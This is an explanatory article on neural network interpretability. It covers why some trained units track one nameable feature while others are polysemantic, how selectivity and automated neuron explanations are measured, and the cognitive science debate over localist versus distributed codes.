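# Why some trained neural networks have interpretable individual units and others do not

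## Units, features and coordinate systems

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or text, into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple elements called units, or neurons. Training sets the strengths of the connections between units, and any meaning a unit has comes from this process, not from a designer. In some trained networks a single unit responds to one thing that a person can name, while in others each unit responds to a mixture of things, and a property of the input shows up only as a pattern across many units. This difference matters most in interpretability, the study of how trained networks produce their outputs, because a network with one meaning per unit would be much easier to understand.

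### Two units

*Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017) describes a well-known example of an interpretable unit. Radford and colleagues trained a recurrent network, which reads text piece by piece and keeps a running internal state, to predict the next byte (roughly, the next character) in more than 82 million Amazon product reviews. One of the network's 4,096 units came to track sentiment, although the training task included no labels for favourable or unfavourable reviews. On IMDB film reviews, the unit's values fell into two clearly separate groups, one for positive reviews and one for negative. A threshold on that unit alone classified the reviews with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. When Radford and colleagues held the unit at its positive extreme, the network generated favourable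 reviews, and when they held it at its negative extreme, the network generated complaints with some stray praise mixed in.

They inferred from the small gap between 92.30% and 92.88% that this one unit held almost everything the network retained about sentiment. The unit does track sentiment, but that inference was too strong, because the network also holds the same information elsewhere. In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) deleted the unit and retrained the classifier on the remaining units. Accuracy on IMDB fell only from 92.28% to 91.77%, and it rose slightly on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which consists of single sentences from film reviews. They also drew 100 units at random, a thousand times over, and most draws gave a better classifier than the sentiment unit alone. That comparison is uneven because it sets 100 units against one,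 but the deletion result does not depend on it.

A single unit in an image classifier can respond to unrelated things. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) examined the 100 images that most strongly activated each of the 2,048 units in the layer just before the output of ResNet-50, a network that classifies photographs. The images for unit 1929 showed lipsticks and wild boars, and unit 1381 responded to printed letters and orcas. In the same layer, unit 1498 responded to lines and unit 712 to coral-like structure, with no obvious second meaning for either.

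To estimate how common mixed units were, Dreyer and colleagues used a second model that places similar images close together. They split each unit's images into two clusters and compared the distances between clusters with the distances within them. A few hundred of the 2,048 units stood out as mixed. All the units in this layer share an architecture, a training set and an activation function, so any explanation based only on those factors must allow for variation within a layer.

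### How a layer computes

A unit computes its value in two steps. It multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, the strength of that connection, and adds up the results together with a constant. It then passes the total through an activation function:

*h* = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*)

Here the *x* values come from the previous layer, the *w* values are the weights, *b* is the constant and *f* is the activation function. A common choice for *f* is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative totals with zero and leaves positive totals unchanged. One unit can therefore excite another through a positive weight or inhibit it through a negative one.

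A layer's activation vector is the list of its units' values. For a layer with 2,048 units, this vector is a point in a space with 2,048 axes, one per unit. This coordinate system is the layer's native basis. The weighted sums involve no preference for these axes over other directions in the space, but the activation function acts on each unit separately, which may give individual units a special role.

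Transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, contain both kinds of space. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the design as a series of layers that all read from and add to a shared vector, the residual stream. The model keeps one stream for each token (a word or piece of a word), which is the sum of the token's initial encoding and the outputs of all layers so far. Attention layers copy information from one token's stream to another's. Multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers work on each token separately. They take weighted sums of the stream, apply the activation function unit by unit, and add the result back through another set of weights. An MLP layer typically has four times as many units as the stream has dimensions.

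No activation function acts on the residual stream itself, so rotating the whole stream, and rotating the weights that read from and write to it to match, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. The stream's individual coordinates should therefore have no special meaning. In an MLP layer, a rotation of this kind would change what the activation function does, so the axes there differ from other directions. Researchers call a coordinate system a privileged basis if the architecture or the training treats it differently from its rotations.

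Trained transformers do not fully match the theory that the axes of the residual stream are arbitrary. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) reports that in a model with 200 million weights and a stream of 1,280 coordinates, 20 to 60 coordinates took extreme values in a typical layer. If the axes were arbitrary, large values should have been spread over many coordinates. Models trained with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers performed just as well, but the extreme values vanished from their streams. The paper tentatively attributes the extreme values to Adam, the standard training algorithm, because Adam rescales the update to each weight separately and so depends on the choice of coordinates even where the architecture does not.

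### Features, directions and axes

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, whether or not any single unit tracks it. The term is hard to define more precisely, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three definitions. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, which makes "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat". The second counts only properties that people understand, which excludes anything a protein-folding model might have discovered that chemists have not. Elhage and colleagues lean towards the third, which defines a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a unit. They admit that this is slightly circular. It is particularly awkward for explaining why units match features, because it assumes that they would if the network had enough units.

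A direction combines units in fixed proportions, for example three parts of unit 1 to one part of unit 2. The axis of a single unit is the direction that includes only that unit. When a network stores features along directions, its activation vector is the sum of the active features' directions, each scaled by how strongly the feature is present. A unit in the next layer already computes a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can use that sum to pick out a feature. *Toy Models of Superposition* gives this as one reason to expect networks to store features this way.

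The directions that represent concepts need not line up with the coordinate axes. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) illustrates this with a system of three coordinates. If the system encodes "noun" as (1, 0, 0), "singular" as (0, 1, 0) and "animal" as (0, 0, 1), each coordinate has one meaning. The system could instead encode them as (0.5, −3, 2), (1.5, 7, 4) and (6, −2.5, 1) and, provided that no activation function intervenes, produce identical outputs once the surrounding weights are adjusted. Each concept still has its own direction, but the first coordinate is now non-zero for all three.

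Discussions of interpretable units often run together three questions that this example keeps apart:

- Does the network represent the feature at all?
- Does the feature lie along a direction?
- Is that direction the axis of a unit?

A network might encode a property without representing it as a direction, in which case no single weighted sum of activations could recover it. The essay *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* cites an experiment on the image classifier InceptionV1 in which researchers scaled a layer's activations up or down, and the network's label for a picture changed from "cougar" to "fire screen". If directions carried all the meaning, scaling should have changed only the strength of the features. The essay still considers it plausible that features along directions explain the vast majority of what networks do.

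For sentiment, the answers can differ widely between networks. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) looked for sentiment in the residual streams of GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of transformers. They applied five methods to simple film-review sentences built from positive and negative words. In the first layer of the smallest GPT-2, the five resulting directions largely agreed, with cosine similarities between 0.73 and 0.99 (1 means the same direction). A random direction had a similarity below 0.03 with each of them. When they removed the sentiment direction, a model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy at classifying sentences from the Stanford treebank.

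A direction that predicts sentiment well does not always control the output well. Tigges and colleagues also swapped the value along each direction between positive and negative sentences in a Pythia model. Swapping along the direction they had optimised for changing the model's answer flipped the answer in 53.5% of cases, while swapping along the other four flipped it in 12% to 17%. Still, the answers to the first two questions are a fairly clear yes. The answer to the third is no, since the directions drew on many coordinates of the stream. For the recurrent network of Radford and colleagues, all three answers are yes. The networks differ in training data as well as design, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause. Radford and colleagues suspected the design, because their network multiplies its state unit by unit at every step, which may encourage features to align with individual axes.

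### One meaning or several

A unit is monosemantic if it responds to one coherent feature and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. The lipstick-and-boar unit is polysemantic. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, found another, in InceptionV1, that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. To check that it was not detecting some subtle shared shape, they generated images to activate it, and these showed whiskers and eyes, furry legs, or shiny car fronts. Polysemantic units also make the connections in a network hard to interpret. If a unit with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships.

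A unit that responds to varied inputs is not necessarily polysemantic. InceptionV1 also has a unit that responds to dog heads facing either left or right, which Olah and colleagues count as one feature that the network assembles from two cases. It can be hard to tell whether a unit represents one feature or several. Unit 271 in ResNet-50 responds to toy windmills and dogs' ears, which are different objects but are both triangular. The automatic measure that Dreyer and colleagues used put the windmills and the dogs in separate clusters, which they acknowledge as a weakness of the measure.

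"Polysemantic" describes an observation without explaining it. A popular explanation is feature superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, along overlapping directions. Polysemantic coordinates can also occur without superposition, as in the three-coordinate example above, which has equal numbers of features and dimensions.

### Sparse is not the same as selective

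In a sparse code, few units are active for any one input. A unit is selective to the extent that its response separates one class or feature from all others. Neuroscientists measure the two properties separately, as *Target-dependent routing of sensory information in the olfactory system* does for responses to smells. Population sparseness measures how few cells respond to a given stimulus. Lifetime sparseness measures how few stimuli a given cell responds to, so it roughly indicates how selective the cell is.

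The table below shows how four invented units respond to four inputs, with 1 for active and 0 for silent. The sparseness scores use the formula from *Contrast normalization contributes to a biologically-plausible model of receptive-field development*, *S* = 1 − (mean of *r*)² / (mean of *r*²), where *r* is the response. With four entries, the score ranges from 0, when all are equally active, to 0.75, when only one is active.

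| | Lipstick | Boar | Maze | Coral | Lifetime sparseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Unit 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Unit 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Unit 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| **Population sparseness** | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | |

Lipstick activates only unit 1 of the four, the sparsest possible response, but unit 1 responds the same way to a boar and a maze. The response to coral is dense because it activates three units, although each of those units is perfectly selective.

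Something close to the lipstick column occurs in real brains. Hromádka, DeWeese and Zador (2008), in *Sparse Representation of Sounds in the Unanesthetized Auditory Cortex*, recorded from neurons in the auditory cortex of awake rats and found that a sound typically made fewer than 5% of them fire strongly at any instant. Yet neurons there respond to a fairly broad range of pitches.

Artificial networks can show the same pattern in an extreme form. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes attempts to make language models interpretable by forcing their activations to be sparse, in some cases so sparse that only one unit could be active at a time. The units were still polysemantic. To see why, suppose a model has one on/off unit and there are four equally common contexts, A to D, each followed by its own next word. Training minimises the average negative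 logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct word. If the unit fires only for A, the model can give the correct word a probability of 1 after A but only 1/3 after the other contexts, for a loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the unit fires for both A and B, the probability is always 1/2, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the unit with two meanings. This result depends on the loss used here, which is the usual one for language models. Under mean squared error, the two solutions can have equal loss.

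When a layer's units are hard to interpret, researchers usually turn to a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained on the layer's activation vectors. Its encoder converts each vector into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder assigns a direction to each entry in the list and reconstructs the original vector as a weighted sum of those directions. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and enforces sparsity, either by penalizing the total size of the entries or by keeping only the few largest. Bricken and colleagues used the penalty and 8 billion activation vectors to expand a layer of 512 units into 4,096 entries, then examined which texts activated each entry. This method gives researchers a new set of directions for interpreting the original network without changing it. There is no agreed mathematical test for whether the network itself uses those directions,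 and Solinsky and Pakhomov regard the question as a matter of subjective human judgment.

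## What counts as an interpretable unit, and how it is measured

Researchers have no agreed test for whether a unit has one meaning. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* and treat their measurements of monosemanticity as proxies. Most measures compare a unit's activations with labels on the inputs, such as the object class of each photograph, and draw on two proportions. The hit rate, or recall, is the share of a class's images that activate the unit above some threshold. Precision is the share of the images above that threshold that belong to the class. A unit that responds to three lighthouses and nothing else has perfect precision for lighthouses but a very low hit rate, while a unit that responds to everything has a perfect hit rate but very low precision.

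### Measures based on object classes

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, applied several measures to the same units and found that they often disagreed. Four of these use class labels:

- Localist selectivity is all or nothing. A unit is localist for a class if every image of that class activates it more strongly than any other image does.
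- Precision over the 60 strongest images is the largest share of those images that comes from a single class. Bolei Zhou and colleagues, who introduced this approach in 2015, asked people to name what the 60 images had in common, and called a unit an object detector if the share exceeded 0.75.
- Class-conditional mean activity selectivity (CCMAS) compares the unit's mean activation for a class, *μ*_A, with its mean for all other images, *μ*_other. The formula is (*μ*_A − *μ*_other) / (*μ*_A + *μ*_other).
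- Informedness is the hit rate plus the specificity, minus 1, where specificity is the share of images outside the class that stay below the threshold. Gale and colleagues took the highest value over all classes and thresholds.

A single odd photograph can disqualify a unit from being localist, so Gale and colleagues also measured recall at perfect precision, the share of a class's images that activate the unit more strongly than any image from another class. Precision over 60 images has the opposite problem, because it ignores how the unit responds to the rest of the data set. CCMAS depends only on averages. If a unit responds to one photograph of a bus and nothing else, its CCMAS for buses is 1, the maximum. If a unit responds strongly to everything but always slightly more to buses, its CCMAS is close to 0, even though its strongest responses are all to buses.

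A worked example shows how far the measures can diverge. Suppose a data set has 1,000 classes with 1,000 images each. A unit fires at level 10 for 30% of the images of class A and for 1% of all other images, and is otherwise silent. Its mean activation is 3 for class A and 0.1 for the rest, so:

CCMAS = (3 − 0.1) / (3 + 0.1) ≈ 0.94

Informedness = 0.30 + 0.99 − 1 = 0.29

The unit fires for 300 images of class A and 9,990 others, so only about 3% of the images that activate it belong to A. Unlike CCMAS and informedness, this percentage, the unit's precision, depends on how rare the class is. With just two classes of 1,000 images each, the same response rates would give the same CCMAS and informedness, but precision would be 97% (300 of 310 images).

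### The search for object detectors

Gale and colleagues worked mainly with AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. They ran the network on about 1.3 million photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 object classes, and kept the 721,536 it classified correctly. They examined 233 of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer (conv5), where each unit applies one filter across the whole image. In the next two layers, which have 4,096 units each, they examined 2,738 units (fc6) and 2,239 units (fc7).

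None of these units was localist. In fc7, 1,487 units had a CCMAS above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. The highest recall at perfect precision in the network was 0.08, for a unit in fc7 selective for monarch butterflies. At least one non-monarch image activated this unit more strongly than 92% of the monarch images did, even though its precision was 0.97 and its CCMAS was 0.90.

Unit 1199 in fc6 shows why high precision can mislead. Monarchs made up 59 of its 60 strongest images, so it would count as a monarch detector under the 2015 criterion. But the data set contained 1,241 monarchs, so a threshold at the 60th image gives a hit rate of only 5%, and 72 of the monarchs did not activate the unit at all. A lower threshold gave the unit its maximum informedness, 0.82. Gale and colleagues report that at that threshold, over 99% of the images that activated the unit were not monarchs.

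They call this last figure a false-alarm rate, and the lowest for any unit was 96%. The term usually means the share of images outside the class that pass the threshold. In that sense, the unit with the highest informedness, 0.91, which also favoured monarchs, has a false-alarm rate of at most 9%. Given the number of monarchs, at most about 98% of the images above its threshold could then be of other things, slightly less than the published figure of over 99%. The rarity of each class also inflates these percentages. A unit that responded to every monarch and to 1% of other images would have 85% of its responses outside the class. The low hit rates at strict thresholds are therefore better evidence than the false-alarm figures that the units are not object detectors.

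A unit's CCMAS and precision were often highest for different classes, and the correlation between the two measures across units was only 0.38. One unit in fc7 had a CCMAS of 0.81 for both maypoles and chainsaws, but the most common class among the images that activated it most strongly was orangutans, at 14%.

Gale and colleagues also tested human judgement by generating 100 pictures that strongly activated each unit and asking five or six paid volunteers per unit whether the pictures had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80% of the volunteers said yes for 59.3% of the output units, which training ties to named classes, but for only 4.3% of units in conv5 and 3.1% in fc6. Even when people agreed on an object for a unit in these hidden layers, it matched the class of the photograph that most activated the unit in only 34% of cases in conv5 and 23% in fc6. Some of the difficulty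 probably lies in the units themselves. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, a 2016 study of similar generated images, describes hidden units whose pictures blended unrelated things, such as a yellow dog and a bathtub. The search for images that activated a unit often produced the same blend from different starting images.

To check newer networks, the team turned to Network Dissection, a method that David Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017. It uses about 60,000 images with labels showing which pixels contain each of more than a thousand concepts. For each unit, it compares the region where the unit is active with the region that contains the concept:

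Intersection over union (IoU) = pixels in both regions / pixels in at least one region

A unit counts as a detector if its IoU exceeds 0.04. This threshold is low, since two regions of equal size reach it when about 8% of each overlaps the other.

Gale and colleagues tested 49 units that met this criterion for buses, in the classifiers VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. They used 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 300 of which showed buses. Of the 100 images that activated a unit most strongly, at most 58 showed buses, and for several units none did. Still, 58% is almost 200 times the share of buses in the data set. They concluded that these networks have no object detectors in their hidden layers, though they accept that the level of selectivity the term requires is a matter of definition. They contrasted their results with findings from small recurrent networks, in which researchers had found units that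 were fully localist for letters or words.

### Units for parts and textures

A unit can have a clear meaning and still fail a test based on object classes. One that detects wheels would respond to buses, cars and bicycles, and look like a poor detector of all three. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) describes scene classifiers as breaking down scene recognition into visual concepts like this, which individual units detect. Network Dissection can find such units because its labels cover parts, materials, colours and textures as well as objects. Gale and colleagues partly agree, suggesting that unit 1199 responds to some unknown feature that is more common in monarchs than in other classes.

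This reply narrows their conclusion to whole objects, but it does not justify calling unit 1199 a monarch detector. It also makes claims about units harder to refute, because with enough candidate parts and textures, one will fit almost any unit. Researchers can guard against this by naming the feature before testing it on new images.

Class labels can also reveal very selective hidden units, at least in language models. Dravid and colleagues selected one unit in Pythia-6.9B that responded to JavaScript and used it to rank functions in a collection of code in several programming languages. They kept the highest-ranked functions, up to the amount of JavaScript text in the collection. This selection had an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.98, compared with 0.06 for a random selection. Another unit that responded to JavaScript reached only 0.09, because it also fired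 on related web code. The test involved only code, so it does not show how the better unit behaves on other text.

### Explanations in words

There is no standard list of classes for everything a unit in a language model might respond to. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, therefore had another model, GPT-4, write a description of each unit in GPT-2 XL. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, set out the procedure:

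1. Run many text excerpts through GPT-2 XL and collect the 20 that activate the unit most strongly.
2. Give GPT-4 these excerpts with the unit's activation at each token, and ask for a short explanation.
3. Give a second copy of GPT-4 only the explanation and some other text, and ask it to predict the activations.
4. Score the explanation by the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

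The explanations accounted for more than half of the variance in activation for only 5,203 of the 307,200 units, or 1.7%. OpenAI, where the team worked, said that most of the best-explained units were not very interesting. It also said that a unit might score low because it represents many concepts, or because it represents a single concept that people have no word for. A low score therefore does not show that a unit is polysemantic.

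High scores also proved unreliable. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, audited 300 explanations that had scored at least 0.8. They wrote sentences containing words that fitted each explanation, and searched a large body of text for other words that activated the unit. Only 64% of the words that fitted an explanation activated its unit, and only 50% of the words that activated a unit fitted its explanation. One unit explained as "days of the week" responded to Wednesday but not Thursday.

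The scoring method missed such errors because it used only ten excerpts per unit, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a unit responds only to "2000" but its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of the explanation is wrong, but the score will usually be perfect because five random excerpts are unlikely to mention 2001. Huang and colleagues also changed the units' activations while the model completed sentences that depended on the concept in the explanation. They found no evidence that the units controlled the output in the way the explanations implied.

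Later systems write better descriptions. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) described all 458,752 MLP units in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for about 5 cents each. They generated 25 candidate descriptions for each unit's positive activations and 25 for its negative ones, and kept the best of each set. The average score was a correlation of 0.61, which corresponds to about 37% of the variance, compared with 0.55 for descriptions by people. The test still consisted mostly of strongly activating text, with 20 such excerpts for every 5 random ones.

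Another approach gives a unit several explanations. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) used language models to split a description into simple conditions, group the similar ones and refine an explanation for each group. The average number of concepts per unit varied by layer, from 4.5 to 5.5 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 2.2 to 2.5 in the smaller models Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. Refinement raised the average score by 0.05 to 0.10, to between 0.39 and 0.66. The number of concepts depends on how the method groups the conditions, so it is only a rough guide to polysemanticity.

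### Testing the measures themselves

A good measure should give the correct description a higher score than one that is too broad or too narrow. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, illustrate this with photographs of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. An imaginary unit fires for the first three, so "pet" is the right description. This table shows how four descriptions score:

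| Description | Share of activating images that fit | Share of fitting images that activate the unit | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Someone who looked only at the images that activate the unit could not tell "pet" from "animal". This weakness affects any method based on a unit's strongest images, including precision over the top 60 and a recent measure from Dravid and colleagues, who showed GPT-5.4 each unit's top 20 images and asked whether they shared one coherent feature. *Beyond Top Activations*, a 2026 study that used crowd workers as raters, warns that they often make mistakes and may favour simple descriptions over ones that need specialist knowledge.

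Oikarinen and colleagues turned the example into two tests and applied them to 18 measures, using units from vision and language models. In one test they removed half of a concept's labels at random, and in the other they added false labels until the concept was twice as common. A reliable measure should give a lower score in both cases. Only five passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and the area under the precision–recall curve.

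The share of strongly activating images that fit the description never fell when the researchers added false labels. Correlation passed on a random sample of inputs but failed when half of the sample came from the strongest activations, as in the scoring of GPT-2's units. The difference between mean activations, the numerator of CCMAS, often failed to fall when they removed labels. Informedness has a similar weakness for rare concepts. If a million images include 2,000 of pets, half of them dogs, and a unit fires for exactly those 2,000, the description "dog" still has an informedness of 0.999. Network Dissection uses IoU, which passed, but passing the tests does not justify its threshold of 0.04.

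### Comparison with random directions

Even a coherent set of images does not show that a unit is special, because random directions can also produce coherent sets. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed this in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For a unit, they chose the images *x* with the largest value of *φ*(*x*) · *e*, where *φ*(*x*) is the layer's activation vector and *e* is the unit's axis. They then did the same with a random direction *v* in place of *e*.

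In a network trained on handwritten digits, the images that activated one unit most strongly shared a rounded lower stroke. The images that produced the strongest activations along random directions in activation space shared equally clear features, such as a loop at the lower left. AlexNet gave similar results with photographs. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that meaning lies in the space of activations as a whole, not in individual units.

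Their evidence was a visual comparison of a few rows of images, so it could not rule out a modest advantage for units. The result is also to be expected if a layer gives similar images similar activation vectors, because the images that score highest along almost any direction will then resemble each other. Measures that use more of a unit's responses can detect differences that are missed by looking only at the images that activate it most. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) notes that units matched human concepts more closely than random directions did in tests with Network Dissection, including an experiment that rotated a layer's axes.

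The same comparison is useful for explanations in words. Huang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict, from the activations of one or more units, whether a word fitted an explanation. With one unit, the F1 score was 0.60 for the unit that the explanation described and 0.29 for a random unit. With 16 units, it was 0.73 for those with the most similar explanations and 0.69 for a random group. The individual units carried information about their supposed concepts, but random groups of 16 units from the layer carried nearly as much as groups chosen by their explanations.

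Some directions are much easier to explain than individual units. Bills and colleagues started with random directions in layer 10 of GPT-2 XL and adjusted them to raise their explanation scores. According to Atkinson and Feucht, these directions averaged 0.72, while units in the layer averaged 0.15. The comparison favours the directions because the researchers optimised them for the score, but it shows that a layer can contain easily explained features without having a unit for each.

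An untrained network is another useful baseline. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models and on versions with random weights. In many settings, the standard scores were similar for both. They tested autoencoder entries rather than the models' own units, but their results show that a high explanation score need not reflect anything the network learned.

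### The choice of features

Whether a unit is monosemantic also depends on the list of features. Suppose a unit responds to every cat and dog in a data set that contains no other mammals. It is monosemantic if the list includes "mammal", and polysemantic if the list includes only species. Adding photographs of horses could rule out "mammal" if the unit does not respond to them, but "pet" might still fit. Measures of selectivity cannot settle which list is right, because they are calculated from labels that have already been chosen.

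The problem remains even when the inputs are two numbers, *x* and *y*. Bleher (2026), in *The Tangled Web They Weave*, built two small networks to identify a point's quadrant. In one, four first-layer units detect positive *x*, negative *x*, positive *y* and negative *y*. The other has three first-layer units, which mix the two coordinates. If the features are the signs of *x* and *y*, a unit that computes ReLU(*x*) is monosemantic and one that computes ReLU(*x* + *y*) is polysemantic.

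Now rotate the input axes by 45 degrees, so that the new coordinates are *u* = (*x* + *y*)/√2 and *v* = (*y* − *x*)/√2. The two units compute the same values as before, but the formulas become:

ReLU(*x*) = ReLU((*u* − *v*)/√2)

ReLU(*x* + *y*) = ReLU(√2 *u*)

The first unit now mixes two features and the second responds to one, the reverse of before, although neither unit has changed. Bleher concludes that people always supply the meanings. The task still gives some reason to prefer *x* and *y* here, since their signs determine the correct answer. If the task were to classify points by the signs of *u* and *v*, the same argument would favour the rotated features.

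## The cognitive science debate over one unit per concept

Psychologists and neuroscientists were debating what single units represent long before anyone looked inside an image classifier. They wanted to know how a brain, or a network that models one, represents familiar things such as words, faces and objects. Each thing might have its own unit or correspond to a pattern across units that many things share. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) argued for shared units in *Distributed Representations*. They belonged to the parallel distributed processing (PDP) school, whose small trained networks were the forerunners of today's deep networks.

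### Four kinds of code

A code is localist or distributed only relative to a set of items. Plaut and McClelland (2010), in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, illustrate this with a 1981 model of reading. It has a layer of letter units, one for each letter in each position, below a layer of word units. The letter layer is localist for letters. For words it is distributed, because *time* activates four letter units and each of them also responds to other words. For a given set of items, the debate involves four kinds of code:

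- In a localist code, every familiar item has at least one unit that responds most strongly to that item, and this peak response signals the item to the rest of the system. The unit may respond more weakly to similar items, and an item may have several such units.
- In a grandmother-cell code, the items are complex things such as people. In the strictest version, the cell for a person responds to nothing else.
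- In a sparse distributed code, each item activates a small share of the units, and each unit takes part in several items, which may be unrelated.
- In a dense distributed code, each item activates a large share of the units, and each unit takes part in a large share of the items.

The psychologist Mike Page proposed this definition of a localist code in *Connectionist modelling in psychology* (2000) and restated it in *Localist models are compatible with information measures, sparseness indices, and complementary-learning systems* (2017). The definition allows distributed codes elsewhere in the same model. Jeffrey Bowers, in *On the biological plausibility of grandmother cells* (2009), added that a localist unit should not contribute directly to the representation of anything else.

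Without the requirement that a unit's peak response signals the item, almost any large layer would count as localist for a short list of items. Suppose 100 units respond at random to 10 faces. Each unit responds most strongly to one of the faces, and the chance that every face has at least one such unit is over 99.9%.

Sparse and dense codes differ in degree, and units in a sparse code need not be selective. Plaut and McClelland give the example of a neuron in a rat's hippocampus, which may fire at one location in one enclosure and at an unrelated location in a very similar one.

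### The case for distributed codes

Hinton and colleagues argued that distributed codes generalise automatically. Someone who learns that chimpanzees like onions will probably think it more likely that gorillas do too. In a distributed code, the patterns for the two species share many units. Learning the fact changes the connections from the units in the chimpanzee pattern, so part of the change carries over to gorillas. If the person then learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, the connections from the units that all apes share weaken again, and the fact stays linked to the units that distinguish chimpanzees from other apes. With one unit per species, changing the chimpanzee unit's connections has no effect on gorillas.

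Localist models can generalise if activation spreads from one unit to the units for similar items, as Hinton and colleagues acknowledged. They can also reuse familiar parts. Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2015), in *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information*, cite a localist model that reads invented words aloud by applying units that link letters to sounds. Plaut and McClelland (2000), in *Stipulating Versus Discovering Representations*, object that localist units respond to similar items only because the patterns feeding into them overlap, and that Page does not explain how a network would discover those patterns. This is a serious gap in a theory of learning, but it does not show that units for whole items are unnecessary, since Page accepts distributed codes at other levels.

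Networks with distributed codes also degrade gradually when damaged. Hinton and colleagues described a network that learned to link 20 three-letter strings to arbitrary meanings through a middle layer of 20 units, each involved in many words. It produced the right meaning 99.9% of the time. With one middle unit missing, it made 140 errors in 10,000 tests, and the damage typically affected several words slightly. A layer with a single unit per word would have lost one word completely. In 83 of the errors, the network produced the exact meaning of another word. Hinton and colleagues compared this to a reading disorder in which people with brain damage may see *peach* and say *apricot*. Page answers that several units can code for the same item, so that losing one does little harm, but this redundancy requires more units.

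A distributed code can need far fewer units than a code with one unit per concept to achieve the same accuracy. Suppose 100 units encode the position of a dot in a square. If each unit covers one cell of a 10-by-10 grid, a dot that moves straight across the square passes through 10 distinguishable positions. If each unit instead covers a circular zone, centred at random, with a radius one-fifth of the square's width, the dot passes through about 40 zones. The set of active units changes whenever the dot enters or leaves a zone, up to 80 times. For *n* zones of radius *r* in a space with *k* dimensions, Hinton and colleagues showed that accuracy is proportional to *nr*ᵏ⁻¹, whereas with one unit per position it is proportional only to the *k*th root of *n*. The advantage disappears if many dots are present at once, or if neighbouring positions require very different responses.

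Even arbitrary associations, such as those between spellings and meanings, do not require a unit for each word. In another of Hinton and colleagues' schemes, each word activates *u* units and each unit responds to *w* words. A unit supports every element of meaning that belongs to any of its words, and an element becomes active only if all *u* units support it. If a proportion *p* of words have a given element, the chance that a word without it will activate it by mistake is:

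*f* = [1 − (1 − *p*)ʷ⁻¹]ᵘ

With *p* = 0.01, *w* = 160 and *u* = 40, this is about 0.00012. A vocabulary of 1,000 words would then need only 250 units.

Localists reply that critics exaggerate how many units their theory requires. Plaut and McClelland asked whether people have neurons for a particular tulip in a vase, or for a piece of toast eaten once. Bowers, in *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, answers that the theory covers only familiar categories, so a person needs a unit for that tulip only if they can tell it from other tulips. Otherwise, a general tulip unit is enough.

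This answers the worry about numbers, but Plaut and McClelland also argued that, whichever classes have units, some situation will require a distinction those units do not make. If each piece of toast seen before has its own unit instead, recognising a new piece depends on many units together, which they do not consider localist. Bowers suggests that activity at lower levels of the visual system may supply the detail, so the localist theory again relies on distributed codes beneath its item units.

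### The case for localist codes

People can interpret a localist model directly. *Localist representations and theoretical clarity* (2000) argues that this matters more than the computational advantages of such models, because distributed representations are usually hard to interpret and so contribute little to psychology. Plaut and McClelland see no obvious reason why a code that is convenient for modellers should benefit a brain. Localists therefore also appeal to tasks on which overlapping patterns cause problems.

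A network with overlapping patterns may forget older items when it learns something new quickly, because it changes connections that those items also use. Researchers call this catastrophic interference, and items with separate units largely avoid it. In 1995, McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly proposed that the brain solves the problem with two systems. The hippocampus stores new experiences quickly in a sparse code, and the cortex slowly absorbs them into a distributed code, mixed with older knowledge.

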